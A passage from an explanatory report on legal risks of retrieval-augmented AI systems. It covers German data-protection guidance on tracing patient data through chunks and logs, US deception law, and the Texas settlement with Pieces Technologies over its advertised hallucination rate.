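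To honour these rights, the clinic has to build its RAG system so that it can connect every copy of a patient's letter, including the chunks, embeddings and logged prompts, to that patient. Germany's data-protection authorities, which publish jointly as the DSK, warned in their October 2025 guidance on RAG that transparency and people's rights remain difficult to ensure across the whole system, and that organisations must assess each use of the data individually. A provenance record that links every chunk to its original document would make much of this work easier.

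### Deceptive claims in the United States

US consumer law instead bans deception in general. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the federal ban, and states have their own laws. These bans can cover omissions that mislead people about something important. A provider that says nothing about retrieval is probably safe in most cases, but it takes a greater risk if it falsely denies using retrieval or advertises sources it doesn't have.

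Texas has applied this kind of law to generative AI in health care. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that summarises patients' records. At least four major Texas hospitals were giving Pieces patient data in real time, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024). Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. The state alleged that the company's figures were likely inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals about the product's safety.

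The September 2024 settlement included no payment, but it required clear and conspicuous disclosures about such accuracy figures (Holland & Knight, 2024). Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* concludes from the case that states can regulate AI without passing new laws. But because the case settled, it doesn't show how a court would have ruled. It also concerned claims about accuracy, so applying the same reasoning to claims about sources would take a further step.

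That step seems small. Pieces' figure was hard to support because confirming that errors are rare takes so much checking. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate of severe errors is below one in 100,000, someone would have to examine about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. If the pharmacy advertised that every answer came from its approved leaflets, it would instead need a log of the chunks behind each answer. A single customer review among those chunks could make the advertisement false.
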